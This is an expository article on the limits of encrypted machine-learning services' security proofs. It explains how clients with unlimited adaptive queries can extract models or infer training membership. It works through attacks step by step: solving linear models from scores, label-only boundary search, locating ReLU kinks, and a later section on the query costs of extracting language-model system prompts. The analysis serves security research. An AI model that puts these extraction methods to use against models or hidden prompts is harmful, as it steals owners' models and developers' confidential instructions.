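# What encrypted machine-learning services do not guarantee when clients can query them without limit

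## What does an encrypted machine-learning service promise?

An encrypted machine-learning service uses cryptography to let a client get a prediction from someone else's model. The server, which holds or evaluates the model, does not see the client's input, and the client does not see the model. Such services have been proposed since at least 2007. The usual security proof covers one run of the protocol and shows that the run reveals nothing beyond its intended output. It does not address how much a client can work out from the outputs themselves, especially if the client can make unlimited queries and choose each one after seeing the previous output.

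Suppose a hospital wants to run a patient's record through a diagnostic classifier that a company hosts in the cloud, but regulations forbid it to show the company the record. In *Crypto-Nets*, Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014) worked out how a neural network could process such a record while it stays encrypted. The hospital encrypts the record under a key that only it holds and sends the ciphertext to the company. The company's server runs the classifier on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted diagnosis, which only the hospital can decrypt.

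The hospital wants to hide both the record and the diagnosis from the company. The company wants to hide its model from the hospital, since it may charge for every prediction and a client with a copy has no reason to keep paying. The people whose records were used for training also have something to lose, though they take no part in the exchange. Their interest and the company's can coincide. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) point out in *HE-OFT* that a model tuned on confidential records can itself be regulated in fields such as health and credit. In their system, several organisations jointly tune a model that none of them, and no server, ever holds in readable form.

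### Computing on a record the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Write E for encryption and D for decryption. The scheme supplies two operations on ciphertexts, ⊕ and ⊗, that need no secret key and satisfy

$$D(E(a) \oplus E(b)) = a + b, \qquad D(E(a) \otimes E(b)) = a \times b.$$

A server can use additions and multiplications to evaluate any polynomial up to a maximum degree that depends on the scheme. Neural networks contain steps that are not polynomials, such as the rectified linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Xie and colleagues replace these functions with polynomials that approximate them, but the degree grows quickly with the number of layers. If each of *l* layers becomes a polynomial of degree *d*, the whole network has degree *d* to the power *l*, so ten layers of degree 2 give 1,024. Every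 ciphertext also carries random noise that grows fast with multiplication, so a deep network needs larger parameters, which slow the computation. A fully homomorphic scheme removes the limit on the degree by reducing the noise from time to time, but this is also slow. Kanpak and colleagues encrypt only the last layer of their model and let the client compute the rest unencrypted, yet a query still takes between 7 and 29 minutes on a single processor core.

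Secure multiparty computation is another approach, in which several parties compute a result from private inputs by exchanging messages, without revealing the inputs to one another. A common building block is secret sharing. For example, the number 42 can be split between two parties by drawing a random number below 100, say 77, and giving 77 to one party and 65 to the other. The shares add up to 142, and dropping the hundreds leaves 42. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. To add two shared numbers, each party adds the shares it has. Multiplication is harder and requires messages between the parties or random material that they prepared beforehand. For comparisons, designers often use garbled circuits. One party writes the function as a network of logic gates and encrypts the table of each gate. The other works through the gates on encoded values and can decode only the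 final result.

Hybrid protocols combine homomorphic encryption, which suits the weighted sums that make up most of a neural network, with garbled circuits, which suit the comparisons that come between those sums. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) presents a hybrid that returned predictions 22 times faster than the best earlier system.

Some ways of dividing the work between client and server leak information about the model. In a 2007 design that Xie and colleagues discuss, the server sent each encrypted intermediate value to the client, who decrypted it, applied the non-linear step and sent the result back encrypted. The client's record stayed private, but the client saw intermediate values at every layer and so learned things about the model that no prediction would have revealed. The designers had to shuffle the order of the steps to reduce the leak. A security proof has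 to exclude leaks of this sort.

Hardware enclaves can also keep a client's input confidential. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes them as isolated modules on a processor chip that can conceal the input and the program and release only chosen data. The hospital would encrypt its record for the enclave, which would decrypt it inside the chip and run the model there. Confidentiality then depends on trust in the chip and its maker, whereas the other methods rely on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. The enclave also returns the model's answers, and a client can infer as much from them as from answers returned by the other methods.

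### The condition that the proof establishes

Security definitions first specify what a dishonest client may do. A *semi-honest* client follows the protocol exactly but studies everything it sees, while a *malicious* client may also send any message it chooses.

The standard definition of security compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which the hospital gives its record *x*, and the company its model *f*, to a trusted party. The trusted party computes *f(x)*, gives it to the hospital and gives the company nothing. Cryptographers call this trusted party the *ideal functionality*. A protocol is secure if it reveals no more than the trusted party would.

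To prove this, one constructs a *simulator*: an efficient algorithm that receives only what the client would have in the imaginary version, and from that alone produces a convincing forgery of everything the client sees in a real run. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, defines what the client sees, its *view*, as its input, its own random choices and every message it receives. For a semi-honest client the core of the condition is

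$$\mathrm{View}_{\text{client}}(x, f) \;\approx_c\; \mathrm{Sim}(x, f(x)).$$

The sign ≈<sub>c</sub> means that the two sides are *computationally indistinguishable*. As the keys get longer, any efficient test's advantage in telling them apart eventually drops below one divided by any polynomial in the key length. *Per-execution security* is the guarantee that a single run meets this condition.

For the hospital's query the simulator is easy to picture. It generates a key, encrypts *x* just as the hospital would, then encrypts *f(x)* itself and passes this off as the company's reply. At no point does it touch the model. If no efficient test can tell the forged reply from a real one, then the real reply gave the hospital nothing about the model that *x* and *f(x)* did not already contain. (A real reply also carries noise left over from the computation, and the server has to drown this in fresh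 noise for the forgery to pass.)

The condition for the server is similar, except that the company receives no output. Its simulator gets only the model, and can send an encryption of zeros in place of the hospital's record. The proof therefore protects the hospital's input without exception. It also protects the company's model, except for whatever *f(x)* reveals about *f*, because *f(x)* appears inside the brackets on the right-hand side of the client's condition.

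The exception can cover the entire model. Suppose the company's only secret is a number *w*, and the service returns *w* times the client's input *x*. A client who sends *x* = 1 receives *w*, and so has the whole model after one query. The protocol still fully meets the definition, because the simulator can easily forge the client's view when given 1 and *w*.

Recent systems use the same definition. In *Pacifo* (2026), a protocol for image classifiers under homomorphic encryption, the simulator for a corrupt client receives the client's input and the inference output. In *SecMoE* (2026), a two-party protocol for models made of many specialised sub-networks, the client's simulator also receives the output. The accompanying text says a corrupt client is "to learn nothing about the server's private input", which is stronger than the formal definition because the output depends on that input.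 *SLIP-SEC* (2025), on splitting a model between two parties, states more carefully that a party learns nothing beyond the model's input and output.

Designers cannot fix this by removing *f(x)* from the simulator's input. Kanpak and colleagues explain that the protocol delivers the answers, so no system that answers queries could meet a definition that withheld them from the simulator. Designers can, however, choose the ideal functionality. The one Kanpak and colleagues define gives each client one class name per query for a set number of queries, and only a refusal after that. It also lists what else may leak, such as how many training examples each organisation holds. *Pacifo* and *SecMoE* define the security of a single inference, and their definitions include neither a query count nor training data. In both, the server's secret is the model, and the training records enter the definitions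 only through the model's answers.

Security against malicious clients guarantees less here than its name suggests. A malicious client may replace its real input with another, and in Lindell's ideal version the trusted party answers any input of the right length. The definition prevents a client from learning more from a run than it could have learned by submitting some such input, but it does not require the input to describe a patient. A client that invents records and otherwise follows every step is not malicious in the technical sense, and the semi-honest condition, which must hold for every *x*, already covers it.

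### What a client may ask, and what it may be after

*Adaptive querying* means choosing each query based on earlier answers. For example, a client that finds two similar records with different diagnoses can next send a record halfway between them to narrow down where the classifier's output changes. *Unbounded querying* means that the number of queries has no fixed limit. The client's computing power is still limited, so it cannot break the encryption. Neither kind of querying violates per-execution security, but what the proof for one run implies about a long series of runs is a separate question.

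Answers also differ in how much they contain. A classifier computes a *score* for every class, for instance 0.71 for pneumonia, 0.22 for bronchitis and 0.07 for neither. The *label* is only the name of the highest-scoring class, here pneumonia. The security condition counts both as *f(x)*, so a protocol that returns scores can have as sound a proof as one that returns labels. But the difference matters a great deal to the model's owner. Kanpak and colleagues return only labels, because a client with scores could solve for the encrypted layer as a system of linear equations. They acknowledge that returning only labels slows this attack but does not prevent it.

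*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers. The copy is usually judged by its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original. A high-fidelity copy can still be inaccurate, because it repeats the original's mistakes. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested, since a copy may match the original on ordinary patient records but disagree with it on unusual ones.

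*Membership inference* is deciding whether a given record was in the training data. This can reveal private information about the person the record describes. If the company trained its classifier on the records of a cancer clinic's patients, anyone who establishes that a neighbour's record was among them learns that the neighbour was a patient there. The attacker does not need a copy of the model to do this, and having one does not automatically show whether a record was in the training data.

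### Hiding a computation and limiting its output

Encryption and secret sharing control who can see a computation. Apart from small approximation errors, they leave its result unchanged, so the hospital decrypts the same diagnosis that an unencrypted service would have returned. Limiting what the result reveals about the training data requires changing the result or the model that produces it.

*Differential privacy* is the standard way to state such a limit. Let *M* be a randomised procedure that turns a training set into whatever the company releases, be it a model or a series of answers. *M* is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for any two training sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and for any set *S* of possible releases,

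$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome only by a factor of about *e* to the power ε, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and that the service returns "pneumonia" to some query with probability 50 per cent when a certain patient is in the training data. Without that patient, the probability must lie between about 45 and 55 per cent. Somebody who sees the answer can infer very little about whether the patient was in the data. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, so the guarantee rules out much less. The size of the parameters therefore matters as much as having a guarantee at all. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, explains how to judge such claims.

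The randomness is essential. If training and prediction are both deterministic and one patient's record flips one answer, that answer has probability 1 with the record and 0 without it, and no δ below 1 satisfies the inequality. An ordinary classifier has this problem even behind perfect encryption. The company can add the randomness during training, or it can leave the model unchanged and randomise the answers, which is called *private prediction*. How the privacy parameters add up over many answers depends on this choice.

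Differential privacy limits the influence of any one training record but is not designed to keep the model secret, so a client may extract a good copy of a model even if differential privacy protects every patient in its training set. It also does not protect the record that the hospital sends. Xie and colleagues rejected it for their purpose because a prediction concerns a single record, and without encryption the server would see that whole record.

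Surveys of the field present the two kinds of protection together. A report from America's DataHub (2024), a US data consortium, classifies multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and enclaves as input privacy, and differential privacy as output privacy. A service can combine the two. In NIST's description, differential privacy replaces the accurate answer with a noisy approximation, and the cryptography computes that approximation without revealing anything else to anyone.

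*A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026) compared the methods on models for sensor data, considering model copying as well as speed and accuracy. Differentially private training made queries less useful to an attacker but reduced accuracy by up to 35 per cent on one of the networks. Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption protected the inputs and the model's parameters during the computation, but would have needed separate output controls to resist copying to a similar degree.

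## Why does a proof about one run not limit what many runs reveal?

When a client makes thousands of queries instead of one, several runs of the protocol together could expose something that no single run did. Even if the protocol remains secure, the answers together could reveal the model. Cryptographers have theorems that rule out the first problem for a suitable protocol, but they do not rule out the second.

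### From one run to many

Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, notes that some natural protocols satisfy the standard definition for a single run but fail when an attacker coordinates just two overlapping runs. The definition does carry over to runs that never overlap, which covers a lone client that waits for each answer before sending its next query. But a busy service handles many clients at once, and some may be working together.

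Canetti solved this by making the definition for one run stricter. In the older version, an outside observer called the *environment* gives the parties their inputs at the start, collects the outputs at the end, and guesses whether it has interacted with the real protocol or the ideal one. Canetti lets the environment exchange information with the attacker throughout the run. The simulator then has to produce convincing messages as the run proceeds, and it cannot take back a message it has already sent. A protocol that passes this test is *universally composable*.

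The composition theorem applies to any larger system that calls an ideal functionality *F*, perhaps many times. Replacing every call with a run of a universally composable protocol for *F* makes no difference that an efficient environment can detect. *Composability in quantum cryptography* (2010) states the result for many copies of a protocol. If a protocol π securely realises *F*, then π\* securely realises *F*\*, where π\* is a polynomial number of copies of π running side by side and *F*\* is the same number of copies of *F*.

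For a prediction service, *F* is the trusted party that takes *x* and returns *f(x)*. By the theorem, *k* secure runs amount to *k* calls to that trusted party, and a simulator can forge everything the client saw from the list

$$(x_1, f(x_1)),\; (x_2, f(x_2)),\; \ldots,\; (x_k, f(x_k)).$$

Small errors add up over many runs. If we replace the real runs with forged ones, one at a time, and each replacement changes the success rate of any efficient test by at most ε, then all *k* replacements change it by at most *k*ε. With ε = 2<sup>−128</sup> and 2<sup>40</sup> queries (about a trillion), the total change is at most 2<sup>−88</sup>, which is too small to notice.

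So composition holds, and the client still gets the list of answers. The client may choose each *x* after studying all the earlier answers, since Canetti's framework explicitly allows new inputs to depend on previous outputs. The list may also be as long as the client likes, because the copies of *F* run independently and none of them tracks the total number of queries. A cap like the one Kanpak and colleagues impose requires a single functionality that covers the whole series.

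Lindell and Pinkas (2009) explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* that secure computation deals with how to compute a function, but not with whether anyone should compute it. In their example, two people use a secure protocol to find the average of their salaries. Although the protocol reveals only the average, each person can double it and subtract their own salary to get the other's.

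### Four answers that fix a model

Suppose, for example, that a server holds the model f(x) = w·x + b, with secret weights w = (2, −1, 3) and secret constant b = 5. The client sends the zero vector, then e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub> and e<sub>3</sub>, the three vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

| Query | Answer | The client works out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 = (0, 0, 0) | 5 | b = 5 |
| e<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0, 0) | 7 | w<sub>1</sub> = 7 − 5 = 2 |
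| e<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1, 0) | 4 | w<sub>2</sub> = 4 − 5 = −1 |
| e<sub>3</sub> = (0, 0, 1) | 8 | w<sub>3</sub> = 8 − 5 = 3 |

The client now has the whole model. It can compute for itself that (1, 1, 1) gives 9, so it has no reason to pay for that answer or any other. The four runs are still secure, separately and together, because a simulator needs only the first two columns of the table. A client can recover any linear model with *d* weights in the same way, using *d* + 1 queries.

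Some designers explicitly exclude copying a model from its outputs from their security goal. The threat model of *Gecko* (2026), a protocol for private inference under homomorphic encryption, includes a client that trains a copy of the model from the class probabilities it receives. *Gecko* treats access to those probabilities as an intended disclosure and is designed only to avoid exposing anything more.

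### Functions that stay hidden and functions that cannot

How much harm the list does depends on *f*. For some functions, a list of any feasible length is harmless. One example is a *pseudorandom function*, which is selected by a secret key. No efficient algorithm can tell its answers from random ones, even if the algorithm chooses its queries adaptively. If a service holds the key and evaluates the function on whatever the client sends, a client with a million answers still cannot predict the answer to a new input. Here per-execution security plus composition is enough to protect the owner, and unlimited querying is safe because the client's computing power is limited.

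At the other extreme, an algorithm can learn some functions from queries. Suppose an efficient learner *L* queries *f* at points it chooses and outputs a good copy of *f* after a feasible number of queries. A client can run *L* on its own machine. For each point *L* queries, the client sends the point through the encrypted service, decrypts the reply and feeds it back to *L*, until *L* outputs the copy.

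This attack requires only that the service's answers be correct, so better encryption cannot stop it. Neither can obfuscation, which has the more ambitious aim of rewriting a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can see how it works. Anyone who holds the obfuscated program can still run *L* against it. A learnable function therefore stays hidden only if the server eventually stops answering or makes its answers coarser or less accurate.

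### Why trained models tend to be learnable

A learning algorithm produces a model from labelled examples, and a prediction service supplies labelled examples for inputs that the client chooses. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) formalized this connection. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. In one branch of the field, query synthesis, the learner can also make up its own inputs, as a client of a prediction service can. An algorithm from that branch can therefore serve as an extraction attack with little change.

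A client that chooses its inputs can need far fewer queries than one that draws them at random. Suppose a classifier outputs −1 below a secret threshold on a line and +1 above it. Locating the threshold to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, or roughly a thousand for an accuracy of one part in a thousand. A client that halves the remaining interval with each query needs only log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) queries, or about ten. For linear classifiers in *d* dimensions, under some assumptions about the input distribution, the rates are about *d*/ε for random examples and *d* log(1/ε) for chosen ones.

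The client may even find it easier to fit a model than the company did. Real training data contain mistakes and contradictions that no model fits perfectly. But the service's answers all come from one function, so a client that knows the model's type knows that some setting of the parameters fits every answer.

Large language models are far more complicated than a threshold on a line, but they also have structure that a learner can use. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, gave an efficient algorithm for learning an idealised class of models that includes hidden Markov models, which are much simpler models of text. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, came closer to real systems. They consider a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every possible continuation, filled with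 the model's scores on a logarithmic scale, or *logits*. In modern language models this table has approximately low rank, which means that each row is close to a weighted sum of a limited set of basis rows. A client that knows the basis rows can fill in much of the table without querying the model.

Golowich and colleagues use this property to prove that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to logits can learn the model. Query access matters a lot because even a model of rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem, which most experts think is infeasible to solve from random samples alone.

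The theorem does not quite apply to real models, however. It requires the approximation error to fall as a high inverse power of the rank, but on the language model OLMo2-1b the error fell only as the inverse 0.1 power, so halving it takes about a thousand times the rank. Still, the three researchers ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a small story-writing model and got a copy that produces readable sentences.

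This does not prove that every trained model can be learned from queries. An engineer could set a network's weights by hand so that it computes a cipher. Training is unlikely to produce such a network, though, because a training algorithm also works only from examples and would have to solve the same hard problem as the client.

A learnable model can still be hard to copy. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the success in the extraction literature comes from data the attackers already had, and that some published query counts are suspiciously low compared with what active-learning researchers achieve. A client that starts with no relevant data may find it much harder to copy the model. The learnability argument rules out a guarantee of secrecy under unlimited queries, but the effort needed to make a copy has to be measured.

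### A theorem with the gap written in

A security proof can explicitly allow for what the answers reveal. One example is HE-OFT, a system Kanpak and colleagues published in October 2026.

Several organisations start from the same public pretrained model. Each uses its own records to train a small adapter, which it keeps, and a small *head*, the final layer that turns 768 features into one score per class. It encrypts the change in its head and uploads it once. The server combines the uploads into the shared encrypted head. The secret key exists only as shares, and decryption requires *t* organisations. For each query, the server applies the head to the encrypted features and finds the highest-scoring class without decrypting anything. A group of *t* organisations then converts the encrypted label so that only the organisation that sent the query can read it.

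The main theorem about dishonest participants, Theorem 2, uses a guessing game. The attackers control *t* − 1 organisations, which may send anything they like, while the server is honest. They propose two datasets of equal size (the two must also lead the system to pick the same one of its two serving configurations). A coin flip decides which dataset an honest organisation trains on. The attackers take part in the protocol, make their queries and guess the coin. Their *advantage* is the distance between their chance of being right and one half. Kanpak and colleagues prove that

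$$\text{advantage} \;\le\; \mathrm{negl}(\lambda) + \delta(Q_{\text{tot}}), \qquad Q_{\text{tot}} = (t-1)\,Q.$$

The first term covers what the attackers could get from ciphertexts, keys and protocol messages. It is negligible in the security parameter λ, which sets the strength of the encryption. The second term, δ, is the advantage available from the answers alone, and the cryptography does not reduce it. Each organisation may make *Q* queries, and the attackers can pool their answers. With *t* = 10 and *Q* = 1,000, they have 9,000 answers.

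The bound depends on three conditions that HE-OFT does not enforce. Each dishonest organisation must know what is inside the ciphertexts it sends, the noise in every ciphertext must stay low enough for the protocol's added noise to hide it, and the features in a query must be in the range where the encrypted comparison works. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing the value, could enforce all three but would add overhead.

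Proposition 2 gives an upper bound on δ. Anything an attacker *A* achieves by making queries, an attacker *B* can achieve without queries if given the unencrypted heads, up to a negligible difference. This is because *B* can run *A*'s strategy internally and compute the answer to each query from the head. So no number of answers gives an attacker more than the plaintext model would.

This ceiling is useful to the people whose records went into training. If an attacker with the plaintext head can hardly tell one dataset from another, an attacker with unlimited queries can hardly do so either, and Kanpak and colleagues found that their membership attacks on plaintext heads performed close to random guessing. The proposition does not protect the model's owners, because *B* holds the model from the start and a comparison with *B* cannot show that the model stays secret. Only the allowance *Q*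 protects it, and Kanpak and colleagues had to set *Q* from measurements of how many labels an attacker needs to copy the model.

### How much one answer can carry

Without any measurement, one can at least work out how many answers an exact copy must take. A label that names one of *C* classes has *C* possible values. If each query depends only on the earlier answers, a client that makes *k* queries can see at most *C*<sup>k</sup> different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most *C*<sup>k</sup> different reconstructions. Suppose the secret takes *B* bits to write down and all 2<sup>B</sup> possibilities are open. To recover it exactly in every case, the client needs

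$$C^k \ge 2^B, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k \ge \frac{B}{\log_2 C}.$$

A label from a task with *C* classes carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *C* bits. HE-OFT's head for a four-class task has 4 × 768 = 3,072 parameters, or 49,152 bits at 16 bits each. Each label carries at most 2 bits, so recovering the parameters exactly takes at least 24,576 labels.

No number of labels would recover these parameters exactly, because doubling the whole head, or adding the same vector to the row of every class, leaves every label unchanged. Excluding the 768 numbers in that common vector leaves 2,304, for which the same calculation gives 18,432 answers. A client may not need an exact copy, and on this head about 12,000 labels were enough for a copy that agreed with the original nine times out of ten.

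*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) applies the same reasoning to an interface that returns only one token from the vocabulary per query. The lower bound was between 1.5 and 3.6 queries per logit, depending on the precision, and the best attack needed only about one more query per logit. The bound can therefore be close to the number of queries an attacker actually needs. However, it assumes that the client does not know in advance which values are likely, which the paper calls unrealistic. A client with prior knowledge needs fewer bits from the answers.

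Numerical answers can reveal far more than labels. In the linear example, suppose the client knows that the weights and the constant are whole numbers between −49 and 49. It can then find all four numbers with one query, (100, 10,000, 1,000,000), instead of four. The answer is 2,990,205. Reading its digits in pairs from the right gives the constant, 5, and then the weights, 2, −1 and 3. The pair 99 stands for −1 with a carry, which raises the final 2 to 3.

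Exact recovery is impossible below the bound, however much computing power the client has, and may still be infeasible above it. For example, a single 128-bit answer from a pseudorandom function may contain enough information to identify a 128-bit key, yet no known method could find the key in practice.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply the idea to language models. One of the secrets they consider is the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. If there are *K* equally likely prompts and each answer leaks *I* bits about the right one on average, an attacker who wants to fail at most a fraction ε of the time needs

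$$N \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

queries. For a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log<sub>2</sub> *K* is about 1,561. With ε = 0.1 and 10 bits leaked per answer, the minimum is about 140 queries, and with 1 bit it is about 1,400. Real prompts are ordinary text and much easier to guess than random tokens, so the true figures would be lower. An answer made of free text also has room for the entire prompt, and then one query is enough.

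In the experiments, an attack on a system prompt succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. Attackers could make at most 2,000 queries. Two of the methods were adaptive. One adjusts a string of tokens at the end of the request based on the model's replies, and the other uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The number of queries these methods needed was inversely proportional to the measured leakage, so twice the leakage meant about half the queries. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request needed far more queries, and their query counts did not follow this pattern.

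Kaneko and Baldwin give round numbers only for attacks on system prompts combined with two other kinds of attack. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw just the text of the answers, about a hundred when they also saw logits, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. The leakage measured is information about whether an attempt succeeded, not about the wording of the prompt. These experiments are better evidence for the inverse relation, and for the value of showing less, than for the bound on any particular prompt.

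### Answers, protocols and parameters

An attack that uses many queries against an encrypted service can have three causes, each needing a different repair. The cause discussed so far is the answers themselves, and it applies if the attack would still work with a trusted party answering the queries, as it would with the four queries to the linear model. Changing the encryption cannot help in that case, so the owner has to change what the service gives out, or how often.

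If the attack would fail against a trusted party, the protocol may be revealing more than its answers. HE-OFT would do so if a client submitted features outside the required range. The encrypted comparison would then return a polynomial in the scores instead of a label, giving the client information that the ideal functionality never provides. A better protocol can close such a leak, for example by making each client prove that its query is well formed.

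In the remaining case, the protocol is sound but its cryptographic parameters keep it secure for only a limited number of queries. In HE-OFT, the organisations add random noise whenever they convert a label for the client that requested it. A client that repeats a query gets the same underlying ciphertext with fresh noise, so it can remove the noise by averaging enough replies. If it is working with the server, it can then compute the secret key. The attacker learns nothing from the labels, which are the same every time. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that the attack takes on the order of 500,000 repetitions at the noise level they tested. They recommend much more noise and call for a check that rejects duplicate queries.

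## How many answers does it take to copy a model?

A client that sends valid queries and reads only the official answers can copy a model through an encrypted service just as it could through an ordinary one. In published experiments, the number of answers needed ranges from 769, for a linear classifier that returns scores, to about 106 billion, for a small deep network that returns only labels. The number also depends on what the client wants from the copy.

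### Parameters or behaviour

Some clients want the model's parameters, while others only want a model that gives the same answers. Parameters are harder to get, and even a perfect attack recovers them only up to changes that don't affect the output. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Doubling a ReLU's constant and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. So does renumbering the units within a layer. An attacker therefore succeeds by recovering any of these equivalent networks.

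A client can copy a model's behaviour by training its own model on the answers, and the copy may have a different architecture from the original. The copy's accuracy alone does not show how much the answers revealed, because much of that accuracy may come from data the client already had.

### Solving for a linear model from its scores

The classifier head in HE-OFT is a simple example because it is linear and the client computes the 768 features of each query itself. Each class has 768 weights and a constant, so the client needs 769 suitably chosen queries to solve for them. Each answer contains the scores of all the classes, so the same 769 queries recover the whole head, however many classes it has.

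Kanpak and colleagues checked this on a version of their system that returns a probability for each class. The logarithms of these probabilities differ from the scores by the same amount for every class, so they work just as well. With 769 answers, the copy reached a fidelity of 1.000.

A label shows only that one score was at least as high as the others, which is an inequality rather than an equation. But if two inputs have different labels, the label must change somewhere on the line between them, and the client can find that point by repeatedly halving the segment. Two scores are equal there, which gives the client an equation. A client that receives only labels can therefore still solve for the head, but it needs perhaps ten or twenty queries for each equation, depending on the precision it wants.

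### Measuring the cost from labels

Kanpak and colleagues measured a simpler attack. A participating client submits feature vectors of its choice, collects one label for each, and fits a linear model to the results. They compared the copy with the original on feature vectors the attack had not used, averaging over three random seeds and the system's two serving configurations. The tasks were sorting news articles (AG-News), encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) and customers' questions to a bank (Banking77).

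| Task | Classes | Parameters in the head | Labels for fidelity 0.90 | Labels per parameter | Fidelity of always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 4 | 3,072 | 12,000 | 3.9 | 0.49 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 10,752 | 50,000 | 4.7 | 0.25 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 59,136 | 200,000 | 3.4 | 0.08 |

These numbers are 16 to 260 times the 769 answers that suffice with scores. They grow with the size of the head, at between three and five labels per parameter. With *C* classes and *d* features, Kanpak and colleagues fitted the rule

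$$Q \approx 0.4\,\frac{C\,d}{1-\text{fidelity}}.$$

For *C* = 4 and *d* = 768, reaching a fidelity of 0.90 takes 0.4 × 3,072 / 0.1, or about 12,300 queries. A fidelity of 0.95 takes about 24,600 and 0.99 about 123,000, since halving the disagreements doubles the number of queries needed.

Returning only labels also slows copying. HE-OFT needs 443 seconds on one processor core to return a label in a four-class task, so 12,300 queries would keep the core busy for 63 days. If the system returned scores, a query would take 2.6 seconds and a client could collect the 769 answers it needs in about 33 minutes. The delay affects honest clients too, because every label requires finding the highest score under encryption, which takes nearly all of the 443 seconds.

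The rule is only approximate, even within the range that Kanpak and colleagues measured. They report that a fidelity of 0.80 takes roughly 1.5 labels per parameter, where the rule gives 2, and that 0.95 takes roughly 10, where the rule gives 8. The rule also applies only to linear heads on features of this kind.

A more serious limit is that the attacker was unsophisticated. Kanpak and colleagues also tried spending half the queries on halving towards the boundary before fitting the same linear model. This attack did worse than the simple one in 13 of 15 comparisons, because halving produces many nearly identical points, which add little information to a linear fit. With enough queries per parameter, it did better. At 65 queries per parameter on AG-News, its copy disagreed with the original on 0.41 per cent of inputs, against 0.72 per cent for the simple attack.

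A cryptanalyst would solve for the boundaries directly, which neither version does. Each extra digit of precision would then take a fixed number of additional queries, whereas under the fitted rule it takes ten times as many queries. Three boundaries between pairs of classes determine most of the four-class head. Each boundary requires 768 points, and locating a point to about one part in a million takes 20 queries, each halving the search interval. The total is roughly 46,000 queries, plus a few to fix the relative scale of the boundaries. The fitted rule gives 1.2 million for a fidelity of 0.999.

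An older result also suggests that the rule overstates how many labels a very good copy needs. Kanpak and colleagues cite a 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues that copied a similar kind of model with more than 99.9 per cent agreement using 100 labels per parameter, where the rule gives 400. The rule's figures are best read as estimates for a straightforward attacker, since a skilled one may need far fewer labels.

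### Copying a network behind homomorphic encryption

In *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues copied a non-linear model through an actually encrypted service. The model was a two-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, built with Concrete-ML, a publicly available framework for fully homomorphic encryption. The service returned only labels.

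The attackers started with 1,000 labelled images. They made new images by adding a fixed amount to every pixel that belonged to the digit, 0.1 in the first batch of 1,000, 0.2 in the second and so on. They encrypted these images, sent them to the service and decrypted the labels it returned. They then trained copies on the original and altered images. The best copy used four batches, or 4,000 queries, and was 88 per cent accurate, compared with 96 per cent for the original model. The 5,000 queries given in the paper's abstract include the 1,000 images the attackers already had. When the attackers added the same amount to the background as well, the copies were at most 85 per cent accurate.

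The attack did not rely on a weakness in the encryption or on anything specific to Concrete-ML. But 4,000 queries is not a reliable estimate of how many it takes to copy the model. All ten copies that Chaturvedi and colleagues trained in this experiment used at least 1,000 answers, so there is no baseline trained on the initial images alone. Recognising handwritten digits is an easy task, and those 1,000 images may account for much of the 88 per cent. The researchers also measured the copy's accuracy on the original's training images and the original's accuracy on separate test images. They did not report how often the two models agreed.

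### Finding the points where a neuron switches on

Attackers recover the parameters of a deep ReLU network by finding inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. For any given input, each neuron is either on, passing its value through, or off, passing zero. As long as no neuron switches, the output is a linear function of the input. When one switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, and the change reveals that neuron's weights.

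Suppose the secret network has a single neuron:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 - 1) + 4.$$

If the client keeps *x*<sub>2</sub> at 0 and raises *x*<sub>1</sub>, the output stays at 4 until *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, then rises by 6 per unit. To find this kink, the client can query two points and their midpoint. If the output at the midpoint is not the average of the other two outputs, there is a kink between the two points. Repeating the test on shorter and shorter segments narrows down its location.

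The client then measures the slope in both input directions on each side of the kink. The slopes are (0, 0) before it and (6, −3) after it. The difference is three times the neuron's weights, (2, −1), and the factor of three does not matter because the client can move it to the next layer. The neuron's input must be zero at the kink, so 2 × 0.5 − 0 + *b* = 0, which gives the constant *b* = −1. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja) explains the same steps for any number of neurons. Once the client has all the weights of a layer, it can compute that layer's output for any input and attack the next layer in the same way.

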